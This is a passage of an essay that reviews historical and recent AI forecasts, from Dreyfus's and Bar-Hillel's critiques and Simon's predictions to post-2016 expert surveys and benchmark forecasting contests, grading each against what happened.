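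Forecasts about machines for reading print failed in a similar way. In 1957 Erwin Reifler, a translation researcher, expected that in about two years a device would be able to read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimates were that it would take five years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard expected the machines to read only very uniform material, such as typewriting, for the foreseeable future.

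AI researchers counted each success as progress towards human intelligence. Dreyfus objected that this was like saying a man who climbs a tree has made progress towards the moon. Solving an easy task is progress towards solving a hard one only if both need the same abilities, and Dreyfus thought people relied on abilities the programs lacked.

One of these was noticing. Simon had published the words of a chess player thinking aloud, who first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through the moves. The program could imitate the working through, but that left open how the player had noticed the rook. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that the player considered fewer than a hundred positions, so Dreyfus thought he could not have checked the pieces one by one. Dreyfus proposed that cues from all over the board, at the edge of the player's awareness, had made the rook's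 part of the board look promising.

Another was the ability to tell what matters in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program for logic puzzles that ignored minor changes to a formula and concentrated on major ones. But before the program ran, they had sorted the twelve permitted operations themselves, eight as essential and four as inessential. Dreyfus thought the sorting was the part that took insight.

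People also rely on context that nobody can list in advance. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter will never finish, but if it ignores whole classes of facts, it will sometimes miss the decisive one.

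From these arguments Dreyfus derived a forecast for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | Learning nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal problems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading typed pages | Good |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Slight |
| Everyday, informal tasks | Riddles, natural language, recognizing distorted patterns | None |

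He was wrong about chess and about difficult proofs, which programs were producing in quantity by 2026. He was also wrong about language, though programs took much longer to handle it than chess. The order of difficulty in his table has proved more accurate than the limits.

### What a digital computer could never do

Seymour Papert's long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that there is a limit in principle to what computers can do, that the field was stagnating, and that there was a limit not far beyond what programs had already achieved.

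Dreyfus's short-term forecast was that AI was close to a limit. He wrote that the boundary "may be near" and, twenty pages later, that it "is near". He gave no date and no test, so the forecast is strictly too vague to judge, but it was a good warning about the next decade. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier's view that the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years earlier.

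Dreyfus accepted that the brain is a physical system, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could therefore simulate it in principle. He thought this was useless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Without such a simulation, people would have to give the computer separate, unambiguous facts, and he argued that everyday life cannot be broken down into such facts.

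Readers disagree about how broadly Dreyfus meant this. Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the methods of the time. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, read him literally and give no weight to his later statement that he had never called AI impossible. The text supports their reading, because Dreyfus concluded that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines and that in the long run they should think of "non-digital automata". Language models running on digital chips have refuted this claim about hardware.

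He was much more accurate about methods. He quoted Shannon's suggestion that a machine good at patterns and language might have no component with a simple, easily described job, which is a fair description of a large neural network. In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted researchers who used logic and took problem solving as their model of intelligence with those who simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Today's language models descend from the second approach. After more than half a century, nobody has refuted his claim that hand-written rules would not capture context, because the programs that finally handled context learned to do so from examples.

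### The game against Mac Hack

In December 1965, Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", describing the programs of the day. People often say he claimed that no computer could play chess, but he granted that a computer could in principle calculate the whole game.

Elsewhere in the report, though, he did claim a permanent limit. He argued that a program that discards unpromising moves will sometimes discard the winning one, so "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot." That risk was real, but he did not foresee how strong a program could become by searching nearly everything, and the best players can no longer beat the best programs.

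MIT's chess program Mac Hack then beat Dreyfus himself. Papert reported in January 1968 that a machine had "effortlessly defeated" him while one of his papers was in press. Simon still enjoyed the story in 1994, when he told Stewart that Dreyfus had seemed pleased when a ten-year-old beat Simon's program.

The game shows that Dreyfus underestimated how fast chess programs were improving. He had written that the only advance in nine years was from playing badly on a small board to playing badly on a full one, and about two years later a program could beat a casual player like him. The game doesn't support Simon's forecast that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, since Mac Hack was losing most of its tournament games to amateurs.

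### Replies from Papert and Simon

Papert was furious, partly because Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding his program's failures. He called the charge outrageous and said that Dreyfus had just collected the technical problems that Newell and Simon openly reported and declared them insoluble. Dreyfus's own evidence partly supports Papert, since it includes a 1962 paper in which Newell admitted that most of the problems of organizing such programs were unsolved. But Dreyfus also had a legitimate complaint. Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program in 1958, and by Dreyfus's account they published no detailed report on it after that year, although it went on to lose its few recorded games.

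Papert denied that the field was stagnant. He pointed out that aviation's pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers then designing supersonic airliners worked on specialized problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. An outsider who expected a complete aeroplane from each engineer would see no progress. The analogy is reasonable, but someone could use it equally well to defend a field that really was stuck. Papert also overestimated progress, at least in chess, where he joined the bet against David Levy and lost.

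Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Even if every failure so far showed that the task was beyond the computer in use, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. Computers have since become millions of times more powerful, and today's neural networks could not have run on anything available in 1965. Papert did not know that size would matter so much for language, but he saw that Dreyfus's argument could not rule it out.

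Simon answered the puzzle of the undefended rook more directly. He told Stewart about a study of eye movements in which grandmasters looked at nearly all the important squares within five seconds. His group imitated this with a simple program. The program started from the biggest piece near the centre, moved to a piece that this one attacked or defended, and repeated the step. It soon covered the important squares and ignored the rest.

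In another experiment, Simon and Bill Chase showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A grandmaster placed about 24 or 25 pieces correctly, while a weekend player placed six or seven. When the pieces were placed at random, the grandmaster did hardly better than the weekend player. Simon concluded that masters recognize familiar patterns, much as anyone recognizes their mother in the street.

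These results weaken Dreyfus's argument about chess, because they show that something like noticing can come from ordinary rules and memory. They weaken his argument about horse racing less, because the rules of chess define what it means to attack or defend a piece, while nobody has a list of everything that might upset a jockey.

When Stewart suggested that AI had a disappointing record, Simon called this "a myth that Mr. Dreyfus began promulgating". He said that the field had progressed very nicely for 35 years, measured by the amount of research published, and that physics too had alternated between great years and confusion. Counting publications is a poor defence because it measures effort rather than achievement. Dreyfus had compared the field with its own forecasts, and Simon did not dispute that AI researchers had made rosy ones.

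### The box in the pen

Dreyfus took his strongest example from a researcher in the field, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who worked on machine translation and had concluded by 1960 that its main goal could not be achieved. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, uses the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it.

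The word "pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. English speakers who read that a toy box is in a pen choose the enclosure at once, because they know the box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. They can't learn this from the grammar. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out the right meaning, except by a special rule that would fail on the next example.

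Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start research on machine translation. Weaver had proposed that a computer could determine a word's meaning by examining enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows about the world. When colleagues suggested giving the computer that knowledge, he called the idea of a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and an endless number of similar facts. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

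Bar-Hillel also explained why translation looked nearly solved. If a program narrows down a twenty-word Russian sentence until sixteen words have one possible translation each and four have three, only 3⁴, or 81, of the original tens of thousands of versions remain. Most of the work then seems to be over, but he thought the remaining choices would take many times the effort already spent, and that a few percent would never be resolved.

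He forecast that, in practice, high-quality translation would need a human editor for the foreseeable future, and this held for decades. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". According to the textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation projects.

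The claim about imaginable programs has failed. Current language models choose the right meaning of "pen" and can explain the choice by the sizes of the objects. Success on this sentence alone proves little, because people have discussed it for more than sixty years and it is surely in the models' training data, but the models also handle newly invented sentences of the same type. The Finnish experiment of 2026 is better evidence that the ability extends beyond English and famous examples, because interrogators could not reliably tell ChatGPT from a person however long they talked.

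Bar-Hillel was right that surrounding words are not enough without knowledge of the world. He wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write that knowledge down for the machine, when a large enough network could learn it from ordinary text. He had come close to seeing this, as Dreyfus quotes him as saying that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never translate consistently well.

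Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". His claim is now very doubtful for routine prose in widely used languages. It is harder to judge for literature, for languages with little written material, and for contracts or medical instructions, where a single error can have serious consequences and people still check machine translations.

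### The Lighthill report and British funding

The best-known critic in Britain was James Lighthill, an applied mathematician whose report on AI appeared in 1973. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the report was the basis for the government's decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities.

That decision was a kind of forecast, because withdrawing the money made sense only if the research was unlikely to repay it soon. The forecast held for decades for human-level AI, but it proved wrong fairly quickly about useful AI. By 1986 R1, a program that configured computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. R1 was an expert system, which applies specialists' rules to a narrow task, and its success fits Dreyfus's view that computers would do best where people could spell out the rules. Britain restored the funding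 in the 1980s after another official report, named after John Alvey. General-purpose language models have since put the forecast about human-level AI in doubt as well.

### Whom to believe in 1965

Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" and think he was often right for the right reasons, especially about ambiguity in language. They fault him for pushing his conclusions to extremes and for not foreseeing that researchers would find new methods. They also think readers in 1965 had good reason to doubt him, because he was an outsider with no training in AI who contradicted nearly everyone in the field, and most outsiders who do that are wrong.

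A commenter on their article raised a harder objection, that someone who answers "never" to every question about AI will be right for a long time without knowing anything. Anyone who said "not within ten years" about Simon's chess champion between 1957 and 1967 was right, and needed no philosophy to say it. To earn credit, Dreyfus has to do better than that simple rule. He gave no dates, but his explanations can meet this standard, because he said which abilities would cause trouble and why, and language and everyday context did turn out to be much harder than chess.

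Muehlhauser asked himself what he would have believed at the time. He guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study, spent mostly talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have accepted their forecasts. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus's 1965 report. He admits he can't be sure, because he can't read the report now without knowing what happened next.

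Not all the sceptics were worth reading. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found no answer in Taube's book to the obvious objection that the theorem doesn't stop human brains from being intelligent. Readers who saw Taube's argument first might reasonably have ignored the next critic.

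Some of the best evidence in 1965 could be checked without settling any philosophical question. Gelernter's three years and Reifler's two had passed without the promised results. Specialists were also admitting failure in their own subject. Oettinger (1963), who had built an early mechanical dictionary, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique, and his Harvard laboratory had dropped its work on Russian. Researchers have little reason to exaggerate the failure of a project they have spent years on, so their testimony deserved more weight than Simon's enthusiasm or Dreyfus's hostility.

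This evidence was enough to reject Simon's dates, but not to show that digital computers would never understand language, because a missed deadline is very weak evidence about what better methods and a much larger machine could do. A careful reader in 1965 could have agreed with Dreyfus about the next ten years and with Papert about what might come later.

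## AI forecasts made since 2016 and how they turned out

In 1965, AI forecasts came from a few strong personalities who gave no probabilities. Since 2016, researchers have asked hundreds of people at a time the same questions, and others have later graded the answers. Early forecasters tended to set dates too soon, but recent forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated AI's progress on test scores. Forecasts about jobs, companies and public opinion have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

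### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Each respondent saw part of a list of 32 milestones, ranging from beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds to writing a New York Times best-seller. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible by fixed years. A milestone counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to.

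Levermore (2023) graded all 32 milestones in February 2023. By his estimate the researchers had expected about nine to have happened by then, and he judged that ten had. He measured their accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 when it comes true and 0.81 when it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who forecasts 50 percent for everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore found that they would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner, so as a group their forecasts were neither too early nor too late.

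The score is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 9 in 32 chance would have scored 0.22. The researchers foresaw roughly how many milestones machines would reach but had little idea which ones. Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down, which probably made their score somewhat worse. He judges the forecasts more favorably because shuffling the dates at random among the milestones gave a worse score of 0.31. But shuffling keeps the confident probabilities and assigns them to the wrong tasks, so a shuffled forecast is easier to beat than one that gives every task the same probability.

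Most of the researchers' mistakes were to overestimate progress in games or underestimate it in language and code. Of the seven milestones they gave at least a 50 percent but less than a 90 percent chance of happening in time, four did not: folding laundry, Angry Birds, StarCraft, and beating novices at Atari games after twenty minutes of training. Six milestones that they had thought unlikely so soon did happen, and five of them involved language or code, such as writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Researchers in 2016 could have made better use of Simon's 1983 remark that professors would be easier to automate than bulldozer operators.

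In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same list in 2023 and agreed with Levermore on every milestone except writing a good high-school history essay. Alexander dated that milestone to 2023, the year the researchers had forecast, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". But the 2023 forecast comes from only one of the two versions of the question. Grace and colleagues' published figure, which averages both versions, is 9.6 years, or 2026, about three years later than Alexander's date.

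Other verdicts could change just as easily. Rethink Priorities, which also posted Levermore's grading, notes that he changed his mind about StarCraft and about programs that explain their own moves, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft forecast was 50 percent, which scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the whole change came from the other milestone, one of 32. An earlier AI Impacts post, *Atari early*, treated an Atari milestone as reached ahead of schedule, though both later graders marked the Atari milestones as unmet. The post also mentions that the organizers of an Angry Birds contest cited the survey as a reason to try harder.

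### The 2022 survey and ChatGPT

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and about 740 researchers replied. Alexander graded their forecasts in 2023 and found that nine milestones had come earlier than expected and none later. No milestone could have been late by then, because the earliest date on the 2022 list was 2024.

The nine milestones reached early are better evidence, but they shouldn't be counted as nine separate pieces of evidence. Machines had already reached at least three of them before the survey went out. ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed, accounts for five more, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander's tables are also inconsistent about two milestones, transcribing speech and showing a filmed scene from a new angle. He marks both as reached when he grades the 2016 forecasts but as unreached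 when he grades the 2022 forecasts.

The researchers' mistakes about the past are more worrying, because people who don't know what machines have already done are in a poor position to predict what they will do next. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone, yet the 2022 respondents expected it to be reached in 2027.

Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable. In that case, their forecast dates should have moved six years later over the six years between surveys. If respondents had instead reasoned from evidence about each task, and nothing surprising had happened, the expected dates should have stayed the same. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two. This is better evidence of the habit than the cluster of forecasts about twenty years ahead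 that Armstrong and Sotala found, because it compares answers to the same questions.

The respondents did move a few dates much closer. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that within 43 years machines would routinely devise and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. If OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 meet that description, the milestone took a little over ten years, a delay ratio of 0.24, compared with about 4 for Simon's theorem. Nobody yet knows how many of the manuscripts a top journal would accept.

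In 2025, experts still disagreed widely about AI's prospects in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. In 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations. If the proof holds, the first group's forecast was better, though events with a 30 percent chance still happen fairly often.

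### Forecasts of benchmark scores

A benchmark is a set of problems that researchers use to compare programs, so forecasts about benchmarks can usually be checked against a numerical score. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. He asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, how well the best programs would do a year later on two benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects, and MATH contains problems from high-school math competitions.

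Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, reports the results on the website Planned Obsolescence. The superforecasters expected the best program to score 57 percent on MMLU, and it scored 68. On MATH they expected about 13 percent and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the best program scored 50. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and he believed most of his colleagues would have expected less still.

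Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests one way that good forecasters can go wrong like this. Predicting next month's politics teaches them that things usually change more slowly than people think. Expecting slow change helps in short contests but hurts in a field where scores can jump by 40 points in a year.

Steinhardt learned from his mistake, and in 2022 he published probability distributions for the July 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. The actual scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles respectively, both close to the middle. Forecasters in his second contest did less well, again underestimating progress, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

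The Metaculus tournament allows a broader test because it covered more than benchmarks. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a single forecast. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each, he found the percentile of the forecast where the true value fell. If forecasters don't tend to guess too high or too low, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions.

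Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and these opposite errors cancelled out. Its forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, though the difference could easily be chance. Prieto doubts that some of these questions had much to do with AI. One set concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the leading machines lacked the graphics chips that AI programs use.

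Accuracy was modest throughout. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability close to the true value. Spreading the probability evenly over every permitted answer scores zero. Metaculus averaged 0.70 in the tournament, compared with 2.17 across all its questions with numerical answers, even though the tournament offered prize money. About 30 percent of the forecasts did no better than an even spread.

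The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and both groups also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

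FRI's newer panel has already made the same mistake. The median expert expected the best program to score 14 percent in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. The panel was divided, though, and a quarter of its superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030.

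A more enthusiastic group made much more accurate forecasts in 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had 421 of its followers predict the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, helped review the results. Half of the participants expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, a far earlier date than most researchers gave.

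The table compares their median forecasts with those from Steinhardt's first contest. The last column gives the expected gain as a percentage of the actual gain, so 100 percent is exactly right and a lower figure means forecasters underestimated the gain.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 7% | 13% | 50% | 14% |
| MMLU, 2022 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 54% |
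| Cybench (computer security), 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks), 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |

By 2025, these forecasters had learned to expect rapid progress. They may not have been better judges than FRI's experts, since people who always expect fast progress will do well in a year when progress is fast. But within the group, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later.

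Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87 percent of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and 70 percent of those for Cybench. The average across all seven questions with ranges, two of which were not about benchmarks, was 77 percent. That is good calibration, but the ranges are far from independent because they all concern the same seven outcomes.

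### Benchmarks that changed after the forecast

Several of these results are less exact than they look. OSWorld's makers keep revising it, and about a tenth of its tasks depend on live web pages. A major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, so forecasters who predicted 60 percent were predicting the score on a largely different test from the one in use at the end of the year. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6, which doubled the forecasters' error. If the new tasks were easier, the forecasters may not have been too cautious.

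The FrontierMath forecast may look better than it was. After OpenAI announced its o3 model, the survey gave forecasters a starting score of about 25 percent, from OpenAI's own evaluation. Epoch AI did the final scoring, and its evaluations often produce lower scores, with a best figure for o3 of 18.7 percent. A forecaster who correctly predicted how much the programs would improve, and added that to OpenAI's figure, would have predicted too high a final score. Programs can also guess some FrontierMath answers from an informal argument without fully solving the problem.

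Forecasters predicted a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which was too high and may have been unattainable. Together, all the programs Epoch AI ran had solved 87 percent of the problems. Some problems have faulty tests that reject correct answers, and the analyses Epoch AI cites put their share at 5 to 10 percent. If the share were 15 percent, a program that solved every problem correctly would score only 85 percent.

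The RE-Bench result rests on five of the benchmark's seven tasks and on one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Two strong rivals had no score, so the true best may have been higher. LiveCodeBench Pro continually adds new problems, and programs may do worse on later sets. FRI says the answer to its question will be at least 33 percent even if they do. Under this rule, a later set can raise the result but not lower it.

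Problems with the tests don't explain the errors in the 2021 forecasts, because MATH would have needed an enormous flaw to turn a true score of 13 percent into 50. The 2025 errors were smaller, and a gap of ten points on a test that changed halfway through the year is very weak evidence about the forecasters.

### Radiologists, cars and revenue

The neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known forecast of this period at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that neural networks would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. A doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have finished in about 2021, at the end of Hinton's five years, and would have had no trouble finding work.

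Hinton did not specify a test for whether programs "do better than radiologists". By 2021, programs had matched specialists in published studies of single tasks, such as spotting breast cancer on X-rays, so on a lenient reading he was right on time. Read more naturally, the forecast requires a program to do better across the range of scans a radiologist sees, and it is unresolved, with a delay ratio of about 2. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

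A program that read every scan better than a radiologist would still not do the whole job, because radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Simon had explained in 1960 why people might keep doing work that machines could do better. Hinton's advice depended on forecasts about both neural networks and hospitals, but he gave reasons only for the forecast about neural networks.

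Mark Fields, then the head of Ford, promised in 2016 that the company would have cars without steering wheels carrying paying passengers by 2021. His forecast is one of 29 failed forecasts, each by a different person, in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026). Twelve of the 29 were made between 2016 and 2025, which shows that such failures continue. The list can't show how common they are, because it leaves out every forecast that came true.

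The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades those from the previous year. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were right, 23 were wrong and 13 were partly right. The report grades its own predictions, and five of the latest ten fell into the ambiguous "partly right" category. Up to 2024, its predictions were most accurate on what companies would do and least accurate on investment and geopolitics, though it made only four on each of those two topics.

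They say their misses were mostly errors of timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. This hadn't happened by 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. If those controls count as the predicted event, it took at most about four times as long as forecast, close to the ratio for Simon's chess prediction.

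AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown faster than forecasters expected. The AI Digest's participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The error was partly due to the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. Epoch AI puts the correct one at about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold. Only 58 percent of the participants' 80 percent confidence ranges contained the correct answer, their worst result.

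The same people overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6 percent did. They were unusually excited about AI, but they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. They gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cyberattacks, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and the outcomes depended on how OpenAI chose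 to describe its products as well as on what the products could do.

### Moving dates for human-level AI

Grace and colleagues also asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Later surveys put the question to successive groups of researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports the result of a similar survey from 2019, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the other results.

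| Year of survey | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 1959 and 1970, I. J. Good postponed his central date for a thinking machine by 15 years. These researchers brought theirs forward by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, with nearly all of the change coming after ChatGPT's release. They seem to have realized that their earlier forecast was too cautious, though the new date may be an overreaction.

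Differences in who replied may also explain part of the change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, far more than the earlier surveys. In the 2024 round, only about 10 percent of those invited replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

The dates also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 122 years, compared with 45 years for every task. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should have been close. In 2024 they were still 56 years apart. Michie's respondents in 1972 answered only one version of the question, so nobody knows how much the wording affected their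 dates.

One small part of these forecasts can now be checked. In 2016, the researchers gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, but events with a 10 percent chance usually don't happen, so this doesn't show whether the forecast was accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get around the lack of a clear criterion by asking its panel which of several descriptions would best match the state of AI in 2030. It planned to settle the question by asking the panelists again when the time came. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported the result as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. After a reader objected, FRI corrected this to say that the average expert thought 23 percent *of the panelists* would choose the rapid description. These claims are very different, because an expert who is sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose that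 description is also sure that most of the panel will not.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is easier to check because it describes progress month by month. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research and have machines far more capable than people by the end of 2027. When the authors graded their measurable predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had described, which they later revised to about 75 percent. If the pace stayed steady, those figures would correspond to delay ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3.

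*AI 2027* therefore predicted too much progress for the same period in which FRI's experts predicted too little and the AI Digest's followers were about right on benchmarks. Its scenario was also faster than at least one of its authors thought likely, since Epoch AI notes that Lifland has put his median date for human-level AI at around 2031. The grading covers only the start of the scenario. It does not test the boldest claim, that progress will speed up sharply once machines do most of the research, because *AI 2027* did not predict that for 2025.

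## What the record says about a current forecast

The table lists the main early forecasts, with two from 2016 for comparison. Ratios for unresolved forecasts are lower bounds. The table omits the Nobel Prize prediction attributed to Simon because nobody has found its wording or date.

| Forecast | Horizon | Result | Delay ratio | Clarity of the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a program fools interrogators 30 percent of the time | 50 years | Late, 2025 | 1.5 | Clear |
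| Simon, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 10 years | Late, 1997 | 4 | Clear |
| Simon, 1957: a computer proves an important new theorem | 10 years | Late, 1996 | 3.9 | Open to dispute |
| Simon, 1957: computer music of considerable value | 10 years | No fair score | None | Vague |
| Simon, 1957: most theories in psychology are programs | 10 years | Unresolved | Above 6.8 | Clear, but hard to count |
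| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work | 20 years | Unresolved | Above 3.3 | Fairly clear |
| Good, 1962: a machine designs a better one | 16 years | Unresolved | 4 so far | Fairly clear |
| Samuel, 1964: computers 100 to 1,000 times as fast | 20 years | On time | 1 or less | Clear |
| Samuel, 1964: computers converse freely | 20 years | Late, 2022 | 2.9 | Loose |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | 35 years | Unresolved | Above 1.7 | Fairly clear |
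| Dreyfus, 1965: AI is near its limit | None | No fair score | None | Vague |
| McCarthy, 1968: a program beats Levy in a match | 10 years | Late, 1989 | 2.1 | Clear |
| Michie's survey, 1972: adult human intelligence | Up to 50 years | Unresolved | Just above 1 | Loose |
| Researchers, 2016: theorems worthy of top journals | 43 years | Early, 2026, if journals agree | 0.24 | Fairly clear |
| Hinton, 2016: neural networks beat radiologists | 5 years | Unresolved | About 2 so far | Loose |

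Many of the early optimists extrapolated from small problems, Simon from elementary logic to the world chess title and Samuel from checkers to conversation. None of them gave a numerical probability for the date, though Good came close with "more probable than not". Simon in 1994 and Hinton in 2025 relaxed their criteria after the forecast date had passed, whereas Samuel judged his own AI forecasts harshly.

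The five early AI forecasts that came true each concern a single ability, such as playing chess or holding a conversation. Of the five still unresolved, four require a machine that can do more or less everything. The known ratios therefore come from the easier forecasts, and anyone who applies them to human-level AI is applying them to a different kind of event.

The subject of a forecast also mattered, since Samuel was right about computers and wrong about AI in the same article. Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel gave no dates, so the table can't be used to rank the critics against the optimists. The critics' mistake was to call some things impossible that machines have since done.

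### Multiplying a forecast by its usual delay

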